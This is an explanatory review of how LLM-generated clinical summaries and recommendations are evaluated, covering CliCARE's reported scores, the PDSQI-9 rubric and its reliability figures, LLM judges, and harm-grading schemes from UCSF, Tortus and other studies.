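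On CancerEHR, CliCARE raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 2.735 to 4.976 for summaries and from 2.818 to 4.965 for recommendations. Gains of more than two points on a five-point scale are hard to attribute to a slightly generous judge, and all four large models improved by at least 1.3 points on both tasks. The gains on MIMIC-Cancer were smaller, and one small model got slightly worse at recommendations. MedRAG, a competing method that also uses a knowledge graph, beat CliCARE on summaries there when both used Gemini, 4.476 to 4.398. Li and colleagues call CliCARE's advantage significant but report no statistical test of it. Later evaluations have used statistical models to compare systems.

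The 4.976 is also suspicious. Li and colleagues don't explain how they combined the four dimensions into one number. If they took a plain average, Gemini's summaries must have averaged at least 4.90 on every dimension, including actionability, where a 5 requires a measurable, personal action plan. A summary of the past doesn't normally contain one. Either the judges read the anchor very loosely, or they left the dimension out for summaries, or the summaries included advice. Scores this close to the top also leave little room to tell good texts from better ones (a ceiling effect).

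Summaries and recommendations also got almost the same average scores, differing by no more than about 0.2 points across all eight models, both collections and both methods. This may be because a model that understands the record does both jobs well. It could also be a halo effect, in which a judge forms one impression and applies it to both scores. The scores should be able to differ because, as the invented patient shows, a model can summarise a record accurately and then recommend the wrong drug.

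### Two sets of averages and a missing appendix

The 2025 version has a second table of scores in its appendix, and the averages there don't match those in the main results. For Gemini's summaries of CancerEHR records, standard retrieval scores 1.804 in the appendix and 2.735 in the main table, while CliCARE, under the name CliPAGE, scores 4.938 and 4.976. CliCARE comes first on CancerEHR in both tables, and its lead over standard retrieval is larger in the appendix. On MIMIC-Cancer, the ranking differs between the tables. In the appendix, CliCARE with Gemini scores 4.198 for summaries, behind three rival methods at 4.477, 4.442 and 4.381. With the small Qwen model, it is behind two rivals in the appendix but narrowly first in the main table.

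The paper does not explain the difference. Nearly all the medians and quartiles in the appendix are whole numbers, even where the averages are in the middle of the scale, which fits single whole-number ratings better than an average over three judges and four dimensions. The figures might come from one LLM judge or from the doctors. If they came from the doctors, the three-judge panel scored Gemini with standard retrieval almost a full point too high on CancerEHR, and the doctors did not rate CliCARE highest on MIMIC-Cancer. This is speculation, and the questionnaire's description mentions only CancerEHR records, although a figure caption refers to physicians' ratings on both collections.

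The paper gives no evidence on judge bias. Li and colleagues write that they verified the presence of the known biases in their own setting and refer readers to an appendix, but that appendix reports BLEU and ROUGE scores and contains nothing about bias. It also shows that on CancerEHR, the outputs of the three Mistral-based models shared fewer words with the reference when the models used CliCARE than when they used standard retrieval, although the judges scored the CliCARE outputs higher. Word overlap reflects clinical quality poorly, so this result isn't strong evidence against CliCARE, and it doesn't show whether the judges are biased.

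Li and colleagues published a revised version in the AAAI conference proceedings on 14 March 2026, but it doesn't resolve any of these problems. The main results are unchanged, and the appendices, the anchors, the questionnaire and the second set of averages are gone. The paper still includes the statement about verifying judge bias but no longer refers to any evidence for it. It gives the names of the four dimensions and the correlation of 0.7, but doesn't explain what a text had to look like to earn a 5.

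## PDSQI-9: anchors that count errors, and raters trained to use them

Developers at the University of Wisconsin, the hospital records software company Epic and several other institutions posted the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) online in January 2025. A panel of experts settled its anchors, and doctors practised with them before scoring 200 summaries, whereas doctors don't seem to have scored anything with CliCARE's anchors.

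PDSQI-9 is for summaries only. An LLM reads the notes from a patient's earlier visits and summarizes them for a doctor in a stated specialty who is about to see the patient. The rater gets the same notes, the summary and the doctor's specialty.

### An older scale for doctors' own notes

PDSQI-9 adapts PDQI-9, a 2012 instrument for rating notes that doctors write themselves. Raters using PDQI-9 judge whether a note is up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of US veterans' clinics, reports that raters read a short description of an ideal note for each attribute and then choose a number from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Extremely"). The ideal accurate note is true and free of incorrect information, but raters have no rule for how many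 errors, or which ones, turn a 5 into a 3. The study's researchers dropped "useful" because they couldn't decide how to apply "extremely relevant" in practice.

The PDQI-9's developers reported an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.83 in 2012, but results elsewhere were much worse. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, had emergency physicians and nurses in Australia rate 220 notes, with two raters for each. The correlation between the two raters was only 0.07. Yet each rater's nine scores for a note agreed closely with each other (Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items on a questionnaire rise and fall together, was 0.93). Apparently each rater scored all nine items from a general impression of the note, and the two raters' impressions had little in common.

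PDQI-9 also has no item for invented facts, because nobody in 2012 expected a note to contain them. Some researchers add one. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, a January 2026 study of software that writes up consultations, kept eight of the nine items and added "free from hallucination" and "free from bias".

The Wisconsin team replaced "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with "cited", which covers whether statements point to the right source notes, and "stigmatizing", a yes-or-no item about language that demeans the patient. They wrote a separate anchor for every score from 1 to 5 on each of the other eight attributes, whereas CliCARE leaves 2 and 4 undescribed.

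### Agreeing on the words

Nine experts reviewed the draft in three rounds of a semi-Delphi process, in which a panel comments on a draft, the developers revise it, and the panel reviews it again, until its members agree. The developers then ran a pilot test. Before the main study, the raters studied three example cases that included the notes, the LLM's summary and the scores. They also attended live training and worked through practice cases.

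This is close to the procedure Tam and colleagues recommend. Because the exemplar cases are public, another hospital can train its own doctors on them. If a hospital copies only the rubric, its doctors may agree less with each other. The validation study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so how much less is unknown.

### The accuracy and thoroughness scales

In paraphrase, these are the anchors for the two dimensions that matter most for safety:

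| Score | Accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement can be traced back to the notes | No pertinent or potentially pertinent omissions |
| 4 | At least one statement has the wrong source or timing but is still factual about diagnosis, treatment and so on | Some potentially pertinent omissions |
| 3 | At least one statement comes from a note but is in the wrong context, for example with the wrong specificity for a diagnosis or treatment | One pertinent omission |
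| 2 | One major error, with an overt fabrication or falsification | One pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones |
| 1 | Several major errors, with overt fabrications or falsifications | More than one pertinent omission |

Fabrication and falsification have their usual meanings, except that a falsification must change critical details. Omissions have their own scale and never count as falsifications.

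An omission is pertinent if the intended reader needs the missing information, and potentially pertinent if the reader might have wanted it. The same omission can therefore lower the score more for one specialty than for another. Leaving out an old knee injury could be a pertinent omission for an orthopaedic surgeon but barely matter to an oncologist.

If an LLM faithfully copies a doctor's mistake from the notes, raters don't count it as an error. For example, if the notes wrongly gave a tumour's size as 2.1 cm, a summary that also said 2.1 cm would keep its accuracy score of 5. Raters need this rule because they have only the notes to check against, and it avoids penalising the LLM for someone else's mistake. But a summary with a high accuracy score can still mislead the doctor who reads it if the notes are wrong.

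### Scoring the invented patient

The summary of the invented breast cancer patient omits the fall in her heart function (LVEF) from 62% to 48%, which should pause her trastuzumab. An oncologist needs that fact, so the omission is pertinent, and because it is the only pertinent omission, the summary scores a 3 for thoroughness on PDSQI-9. It would get the same score if the missing fact were much less important, as long as the rater still considered it pertinent. Under CliCARE's wording, the summary would probably score a 1.

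The order in which the two rubrics rank bad summaries can even reverse:

| What the summary leaves out | PDSQI-9, thorough | CliCARE, completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The fall in LVEF | 3 | 1 |
| The fall in LVEF, a normal bone scan and a family history of diabetes | 2 | 1 |
| Her blood pressure tablets and her thyroid disease | 1 | About 2 |

The last row assumes that the rater considers both facts pertinent. If so, the summary that omits the danger to her heart scores higher than one with two ordinary gaps, and would pass at a hospital that accepts any score of 3 or more.

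Counting errors is still defensible. Deciding whether the reader needs a fact and counting are both easier than judging an error's consequences, which CliCARE requires. Sorting facts into pertinent and potentially pertinent also accounts for some of the severity, though with only two grades.

Raters can still count the same errors differently. One rater could treat the missing heart measurements as a single omission, while another counts the current LVEF and the drop since treatment began as two, which lowers the score from 3 to 1. The anchors also don't cover a summary with one pertinent omission and exactly one potentially pertinent omission, which falls between 3 and 2.

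The accuracy scale leaves a wider choice. The summary gives the tumour as 2.1 cm, but the record has 2.4 cm. A strict rater would call this a falsification and give it a 2, but that anchor requires a "major" error, and this one doesn't change the tumour's category or the treatment. The anchors for 3 and 4 don't fit either, because they describe statements that do come from the notes but are in the wrong context or have the wrong source or date. No anchor covers a small, harmless falsification, so a rater could defend any score from 2 to 4.

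A more dangerous case would be a summary that gave her LVEF as 62% without a date, because that figure in the notes is from before treatment. A lenient rater could treat this as a timing error and give a 4, while a stricter one would give a 2 for a major falsification, since the summary misstates the current condition of her heart. The rubric's wording alone doesn't settle such questions, but training and exemplar cases can settle them for a group of raters, which is probably why the developers put effort into both.

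Raters can't sensibly use PDSQI-9 to score the recommendation, because new advice isn't in the notes.

### Seven physicians, 779 evaluations

In the validation study, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, seven physicians completed 779 evaluations of the 200 summaries that GPT-4o, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 3 8B had written. Each evaluation took about ten minutes, for a total of roughly 130 hours.

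The main result is an ICC of 0.867, which is good by the usual labels, but Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores is 0.575, too low to be called good. The gap is wider for individual dimensions. The ICC is 0.791 and alpha is 0.394 for "accurate", and they are 0.500 and 0.146 for "comprehensible".

The two numbers differ mostly because the study used ICC(3,k), which measures the reliability of the five raters' average score, while alpha measures how well individual raters agree. Averages are steadier than single scores because one doctor's harsh reading and another's generous one partly cancel out.

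The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, converts one kind of figure into the other. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability R of the average of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Rearranged to find r, it becomes

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.867 and k = 5, r = 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.867 / 1.532, or 0.57. This is almost exactly the alpha of 0.575. The same calculation for the two dimensions also lands near their alphas:

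| | Five raters (reported ICC) | Two raters (calculated) | One rater (calculated) | Reported alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.867 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.575 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.146 |

A reliability of 0.57 means that 57% of the variation in one doctor's scores reflects differences between the summaries, and the rest is disagreement or noise. If the doctor's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the typical error in a single score is about two-thirds of a point, and around one score in twenty is off by more than 1.3 points. For accuracy alone, more than half of the variation is noise. A study would need about 20 raters to raise the reliability of the comprehensibility score to 0.8.

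Researchers may choose PDSQI-9 for its ICC of 0.867, but that figure applies only if five doctors score every summary, and many studies have one or two raters. Having fewer raters matters less for comparing models, because random errors mostly average out over a hundred summaries, but it matters a lot when a hospital wants to know whether one particular summary is safe.

Some studies report reliability both for a single rater and for the average of several. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (October 2026) gives an ICC for accuracy of 0.250 for one rater and 0.500 for the average of three. For patient safety, the ICCs are 0.246 and 0.494, so the study treats differences between models on patient safety as provisional. *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, in which observers rated chimpanzees on 24 traits, also reports both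 figures.

The 0.867 may also overstate how well the raters agreed, because ICC(3,k) measures consistency and so ignores a rater who is always one point stricter than the others. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the consistency and absolute-agreement versions side by side, because a gap between them indicates this kind of bias. If each doctor in a study reads a different batch of summaries, a strict doctor will make a good batch look bad, and the consistency ICC won't show it. Alpha is close to the one-rater figure, which suggests that the Wisconsin physicians were about equally strict, perhaps because of the training.

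The published 95% confidence interval, 0.867 to 0.868, is also far too narrow. For 200 summaries and five raters, the standard method gives roughly 0.83 to 0.89.

### Why bad summaries raise the ICC

The developers deliberately included bad summaries because an instrument is useless if its scores don't separate bad summaries from good ones. PDSQI-9 scores did separate them. But the bad summaries also widened the range of scores, which raises reliability even if the doctors rate exactly as before.

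The reliability of one rater is the variance in the summaries' real quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the raters' errors. At a reliability of 0.57, the quality variance is about 1.3 times the error variance. If a hospital tests one decent model whose summaries have half the quality variance, and its doctors make errors of the same size, the ratio falls to 0.65. The reliability of one doctor is then 0.65 / 1.65, or 0.39, and the reliability of five doctors' average falls from 0.87 to 0.77. The hospital may conclude that its doctors are worse raters than Wisconsin's, when the only difference is that the summaries they rated were closer in quality.

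### Thirty-one clinicians in Flanders

The Ghent study, *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), shows the effect of leaving out the bad summaries. In it, 31 clinicians, nearly all physicians, assessed summaries of the same 30 Dutch discharge letters. The letters came from real records that physicians had altered to protect the patients' identity. GPT-4o wrote all the summaries from one prompt.

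Each clinician answered 96 questions per summary instead of scoring broad dimensions. Sixty-one were about layout, such as whether a section was present. Thirty-three were about content, such as whether the admission date was correct. A clinician who answered "no" to a content question had to choose between missing information, irrelevant details and hallucination. The last two were an overall rating from 1 to 4 and a space for comments.

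Clinicians reported correct content in 78% of answers, missing information in 15.6% and hallucinations in 3.1%. The medication section was the worst, with 67.8% correct and 7.8% hallucinated. Content scores predicted the overall rating, but layout scores had no significant effect.

The ICC for all the yes-or-no questions was 0.945, higher than Wisconsin's, but the median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36, and Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) was 0.221 for content. Deschepper attributes much of the gap between the ICC and kappa to prevalence, since nearly all answers about layout were "yes", which can lower kappa and raise the ICC.

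Averaging explains the gap more simply. If 0.945 is the reliability of all 31 clinicians' average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa. For the content questions, the formula turns 0.908 into 0.24, which matches the Fleiss' kappa of 0.240 for whether the content was right. The overall rating has an ICC of 0.776, which falls to about 0.10 for one clinician, so one clinician's overall rating was of little use for predicting which summaries the others preferred.

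Part of the reason is probably that the 30 summaries were much alike, with nearly 70% of the overall ratings "good" or "very good". The Ghent clinicians had a manual, a demonstration, a question session and a helpdesk, while the Wisconsin raters also practised on cases. Because the studies differ in their summaries, questions and training, the gap between 0.57 and 0.24 for one rater can't be attributed to training alone.

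The medication section provides better evidence that wording matters. The prompt told GPT-4o to "show temporary medication", and the clinicians judged whether it had done so correctly. They disagreed about what counted as temporary, so some marked a summary wrong where others saw no error. In another case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Some raters called that a hallucination. On a typical medication question, only 21 or 22 of the 31 clinicians agreed. PDSQI-9's anchors avoid this problem because they refer to the notes and the reader's needs and don't mention the prompt, although "pertinent" is still open to interpretation.

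### An LLM judge with the same rubric

Each evaluation takes ten minutes, so few hospitals can afford to have five doctors rate every summary. The Wisconsin and Epic team therefore tested whether an LLM could apply PDSQI-9 instead. Croxford, Gao and colleagues reported the results in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, posted as a preprint in May 2025 and published in *npj Digital Medicine* that November. According to the preprint, the LLM judges received the same notes, summary, reader's specialty and full rubric as the doctors, which allows a like-for-like comparison that CliCARE lacks.

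The team used 160 of the 200 summaries to develop the prompts and train smaller models, and tested the judges on the other 40. They ran each single judge seven times and compared its median score with the median of the seven physicians. OpenAI's o3-mini, with five worked examples in its prompt, did best, with an ICC of 0.818. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost five cents, compared with about $50 for a doctor at $300 an hour.

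Later papers quote the 0.818, including *Artificial Authority*, a January 2026 review of LLM judges in healthcare. The figure needs the same conversion as the physicians' because it is also an ICC(3,k), here for two sets of scores, the doctors' medians and the judge's. The agreement between the two sets is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or 0.69, and the preprint's alpha is 0.677.

If the physicians were as reliable on these 40 summaries as in the main study, one physician's scores would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of seven others. The judge therefore did about as well as a typical physician on the panel, much like the best judge in the German study of short exam answers. When the team replaced one of the physicians with o3-mini, or added it as an eighth rater, the panel's ICC didn't change significantly, although 40 summaries could be too few to detect a modest change.

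The 0.818 also seems to pool all the dimensions, because the reported confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about what 300 separate scores would produce, while forty summaries would give about 0.65 to 0.90. Pooling raises the figure for a judge that has only learned that summaries usually do better on some dimensions than on others. A hospital would want to see separate figures for "accurate" and "thorough".

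In the preprint, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made their largest gains over GPT-4o on "cited", "organized" and "synthesized". One summary listed separate facts without connecting them for an emergency doctor, and the physicians' median score for "synthesized" was 2. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for "excellent synthesis", while o3-mini gave it a 2 for lacking an integrated picture.

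Having several LLMs discuss the scores didn't help. In the best arrangement, one copy of o3-mini tended towards high scores, another towards low ones, and a third decided. Even this arrangement reduced the ICC to 0.768. In one case, the physicians' median score for "organized" was 3, and the single judge also gave a 3 because one statement was out of chronological order. Both debaters gave a 5 because they considered the summary chronological, and the third copy accepted their score.

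Croxford and colleagues also checked for self-preference, since GPT-4o had written some of the summaries. GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least a point lower than a Mixtral judge did on 55% of the attributes. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because the Mixtral judge was so consistently lenient that the team used it as the high scorer in some of the debates. The judges' ICCs did not differ significantly across the three models that wrote the summaries, which is somewhat better evidence.

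The team warns that a judge does poorly if the name of an attribute conflicts with its scale, for example if the top score for "implausible" means highly plausible. They advise hospitals to remove attributes they don't need but otherwise to leave the language and format of the prompt alone. This is sensible, since the agreement figures were measured with that exact wording. They were also measured in that hospital system, and the team says validation at other health systems is still needed. A second test, which used a different rubric on lists of diagnoses from MIMIC-III records, gave an ICC of 0.710.

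The judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher, and the difference was statistically significant even though the median difference was zero. Mixtral was more lenient, with a median difference of one point. To reduce this leniency in the smaller models, the team trained them with the physicians' median scores as the preferred answer and those scores plus one point as the rejected answer. This and other training raised Llama 3.1 8B's ICC from 0.332 to 0.560, still well below o3-mini's.

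When each number has its own anchor, one extra point changes a score's meaning considerably. On the thoroughness scale, a 3 means the summary lacks something the doctor needs, while a 4 means it lacks, at most, things the doctor might have wanted. If the judge scored the invented patient's summary one point too high, the result would no longer reflect the missing LVEF. A hospital using such a judge could have a doctor check a sample of the summaries that score 4 for thoroughness, as well as those that score 3 or less.

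## Scoring potential harm separately: emergency summaries at UCSF and the Tortus framework

Under CliCARE's accuracy anchors, a rater finds an error and judges its consequences in one step, while PDSQI-9 raters mostly count errors. Some researchers separate the two tasks. Reviewers first list every error in a summary, and a doctor then grades how much harm each one could do on a separate scale. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist from 2026, reports that a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed the risk to patients.

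Recording errors and grading their harm in separate steps makes disagreements easier to interpret. Under CliCARE, one oncologist might give a wrong tumour size a 1 and another might give it a 3. With separate steps, both would record the same error and disagree only on the harm grade. A team can also have junior doctors check the summary against the record and a senior doctor judge the consequences.

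### One hundred emergency visits

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues randomly chose 100 visits from 2012 to 2023 in which the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated an adult and sent them home. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, each summarised the doctor's note from every visit. The notes were typically about 800 words long and GPT-4's summaries about 235. The researchers instructed the models not to add anything that wasn't in the note.

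Two emergency medicine residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, independently compared each summary with the note under ten headings, such as allergies, examination findings and plan. They looked for three types of error:

- An inaccuracy is a statement that is untrue or contradicts the note.
- A hallucination is invented information, where the correct value isn't in the note either.
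- An omission is something in the note that the reviewer thought the summary should have included.

Inaccuracies and hallucinations correspond roughly to falsifications and fabrications. The residents settled disagreements by discussion, and a senior emergency physician decided if they couldn't.

| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors of any type | 33% | 10% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
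| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |

GPT-4's few inaccuracies were most often in the plan, and most hallucinations were in the plan or under "other" events of the visit. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries lacked something relevant, and in the history of the patient's complaint (10%). A doctor checking a draft could therefore look for false statements in the plan and missing findings in the examination.

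The residents initially agreed on 95.8% of their judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. But if the residents judged each section separately, as the figures suggest, and each flagged an omission in about 7% of sections, they would agree by chance 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa for omissions would then be only about 0.4.

Two-thirds of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, but many of the errors were not dangerous. Of its 48 hallucinations, 15 filled in words that UCSF had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, 11 invented details of follow-up appointments, and 7 invented advice about when to come back. Much of the invented advice was what a doctor might well have told that patient. Excluding errors of these kinds raises the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%. An error count doesn't separate such errors from dangerous ones,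 which is the reason for grading harm as well.

### The harm scale

A senior emergency physician graded every error in GPT-4's summaries, using a scale that the team adapted from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The original is for rating harm that a patient has suffered. The adapted version is for harm that an error could cause:

| Grade | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
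| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The upper grades of the scale are loosely worded. The full description of grade 4 includes lifelong injury, which is also the definition of grade 5.

The mean grade for all errors was 0.57. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more. Two were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out that the emergency team had activated a "code stroke", the alarm for a suspected stroke, and another left out the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. The third was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4 had filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine.

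The mean therefore depends heavily on a few errors. Williams and colleagues list 122 errors whose grades add up to about 70 points, and the three worst account for 14 of those points. The means for each type of error are even more sensitive to single errors. If the note contained any sign that the diagnosis was migraine, the stroke error would count as an inaccuracy under the study's definitions. Reclassifying it would raise the mean for inaccuracies from 0.70 to about 1.2 and lower the mean for hallucinations to 0.30.

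The stroke error, the worst in the study, also shows the risk of dismissing a whole category of errors. It was one of 15 in which GPT-4 filled in redacted text. A team could have discarded all 15 because they look like by-products of the research setting, and GPT-4 probably wouldn't have made the stroke error with an intact note.

One physician, added to the study after the fact, gave all the grades, so the study did not measure whether a second physician would agree. Some grades seem debatable. The residents noted that one summary left out a concern about a paracetamol overdose and another left out a known pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lungs. Neither omission reached grade 4. The physician may have had good reasons, since the emergency team had already sent both patients home, but another doctor might have graded them higher.

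### From sentence labels to a risk level

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate method, borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices. All seven authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes software that writes up consultations, and one is its chief executive. They list this employment under competing interests and then declare that they have none.

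The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and set-ups, mostly using GPT-4 to turn transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor into clinical notes. Each experiment had 25 transcripts. Fifty doctors did the labelling for £5 a note, after training and a test that they had to pass. For each note the process was as follows:

1. Two doctors separately checked every sentence of the note against the transcript. They labelled a sentence without support a hallucination.
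2. They also checked every sentence of the transcript against the note. They labelled a clinically relevant sentence an omission if its content was missing from the note.
3. They marked an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when nobody corrected it, and "minor" otherwise.
4. A senior clinician with over 20 years' experience settled any differences.
5. For the major errors, two of the Tortus employees assessed how bad the consequences could be, and the team combined this with how often such errors occurred.

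The combination in step 5 is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, where each cell gives a level of risk. Likelihood has five bands based on the share of examples with the error, from "very low" (under 1%) through "medium" (10% to 60%) to "very high" (over 90%). Severity also has five levels. For harm to a single patient they are roughly:

| Severity | Harm to one patient |
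|---|---|
| Major | Death or permanent, life-changing incapacity |
| Considerable | Severe injury with recovery expected soon, or severe psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, upset or inconvenience |

Harm to several patients ranks one level higher than the same harm to one, so several deaths are "catastrophic". Confusingly, "major" has different meanings for errors and consequences. An error that changes a patient's management is major under step 3 even if the worst result is an unnecessary blood test, which would be a minor consequence.

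Unlike the UCSF scale, the matrix accounts for how often an error occurs. A hospital should worry more about a moderately harmful error in every third note than about the same error in one note in a thousand. But likelihood in the matrix means the chance that the model makes the error, not the chance that the error hurts someone.

The error rate is also hard to estimate from 25 notes. A single error gives a rate of 4%, so a model can reach the "very low" band only by making no errors. Experiment 11, one of the best set-ups, had no major omissions in its 25 notes, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes. A team would need about 300 notes without a major omission to be reasonably confident that the rate was under 1%.

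### The rates, and what they are rates of

Across the 18 experiments, the doctors checked nearly 63,000 sentences:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 (notes) | 49,590 (transcripts) |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

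I calculated the last two rows by dividing by the 450 notes. They give a different impression from the headline percentages, which have different denominators. A transcript is about four times as long as a note and includes small talk that nobody would write down, which lowers the omission rate.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them are major. That is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, so a company that wanted safer notes would probably do better to start with the omissions.

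The pooled rates also don't describe any one product. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, and this unsuccessful method produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. Another experiment started from notes that already contained errors. A third seems to have used notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the LLM's notes but fewer omissions.

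Single experiments have the opposite problem because their counts are tiny. Between Experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations fell from four to one with better prompting. TORTUS's product page, *The Shell*, advertises this as a 75% reduction. With only five errors, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions between the same experiments, from 24 to 10, is better evidence that the prompt helped. TORTUS also reports that nine sites in Britain's National Health Service now use the evaluation method.

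### Safety on a one-to-five scale

An older and simpler approach scores "patient safety" from 1 to 5 for the whole text, alongside the other dimensions. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this at a New York hospital in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. A handoff note tells the ward team about a patient being admitted from the emergency department. Three senior emergency physicians scored 50 notes from a fine-tuned Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, and the 50 that physicians had written for the same patients. A score of 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no identified risk. The raters had to assume the worst case, that the ward would rely on the LLM's note unedited.

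| Safety score | LLM (150 ratings) | Physicians (150 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | 92 |
| 4 | 60 | 41 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported mean | 4.06 | 4.50 |

(The LLM's ratings actually average 4.02, a small discrepancy.) Both means correspond roughly to "good", and the gap of 0.44 looks modest. The difference looks much worse for scores of 2, with 11 ratings against 1. Three physicians rated each note, so the 11 could come from as few as four notes, but four bad notes out of 50 would still be a lot.

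A single safety score can't show whether a note has one serious error or several moderate ones. Hartman and colleagues partly addressed this by rating the safety implications of each kind of fault. Missing information received a 2 in 13 ratings and faulty logic received a 2 in 11, while no hallucination scored below 4. The LLM's notes scored higher than the physicians' on automatic word-overlap measures.

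Researchers still report mean safety scores. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, reports means of 4.01 for its system and 3.70 for a standalone LLM, along with a three-point rating of harmfulness.

### Mean harm and the worst error

A team that has graded every error still has to decide which number to publish. Suppose three invented models each summarise 100 records, and a doctor grades their errors on the UCSF scale:

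| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with grade 0 | 60 | 48 | 180 |
| Errors with grade 1 | 58 | 72 | 58 |
| Errors with grade 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean harm per error | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Total harm per summary | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Errors with grade 4 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Models A and B have the same mean harm per error, close to GPT-4's 0.57 at UCSF, but A made two errors that could kill a patient, while B made none that could cause more than inconvenience. Model C made the same errors as A plus 120 trivial ones, and its mean is half as high, so mean harm per error can improve when a model gets worse.

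Adding up the harm in each summary removes that incentive, but it still doesn't distinguish the models, because it treats seven inconveniences as equal to one death. The grades only rank harms by seriousness, so a 7 isn't necessarily seven times as bad as a 1. The last row does identify the safe model, and a hospital would most want to see that figure.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024), a second UCSF study, compared GPT-4 Turbo with physicians on 100 hospital stays. Two hospital doctors checked each summary without knowing who had written it, and graded the harm from each error and from the summary as a whole. The mean harm per error was almost identical, 1.35 for the LLM and 1.34 for the physicians. But the LLM made more errors per summary (2.91 against 1.82), and its mean harm per summary was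 more than twice as high (0.84 against 0.36), a difference that the per-error scores alone would not have shown.

The summary scores in that study also seem to hide the worst errors. Six of the LLM's errors scored 4 or more, but only one of its summaries did. Averaging the two reviewers' scores probably explains much of this. If one reviewer finds an omission that scores 4 and gives the summary a 4, while the other misses it and gives a 0, the error keeps its 4 but the summary averages 2. A careless reviewer therefore makes the summary look safer. Taking the higher score, or having the reviewers discuss any error that only one of them found, would avoid this.

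Counting grave errors is difficult because they are rare. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same harm scale on ward round records for 256 poisoning patients in China. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 8 records with a grade of 4 or more (mean grade 0.82), GPT-5.1 had 5 (0.71) and physicians had 2 (0.45). The paper reports that the means did not differ significantly (p = 0.38) but the numbers of high-harm records did (p = 0.02), which would be an example of a low mean hiding grave errors.

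The published figures support the opposite conclusions. A standard analysis of variance on those means and standard deviations gives an F statistic of about 12.6, not the 0.97 in the paper, so the means clearly differ. A chi-squared test on the high-harm counts of 8, 5 and 2 gives about 3.7 (p ≈ 0.16), not the 7.8 in the paper, so that difference could easily be chance. To detect a true difference between 3.1% and 0.8% reliably, a study would need roughly 550 records from each source.

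The study still gives a good reason to grade harm separately. DeepSeek scored highest on the quality rubric, with 24.14 points out of 25 to the physicians' 23.86, but it also made the most errors and had the most high-harm records.

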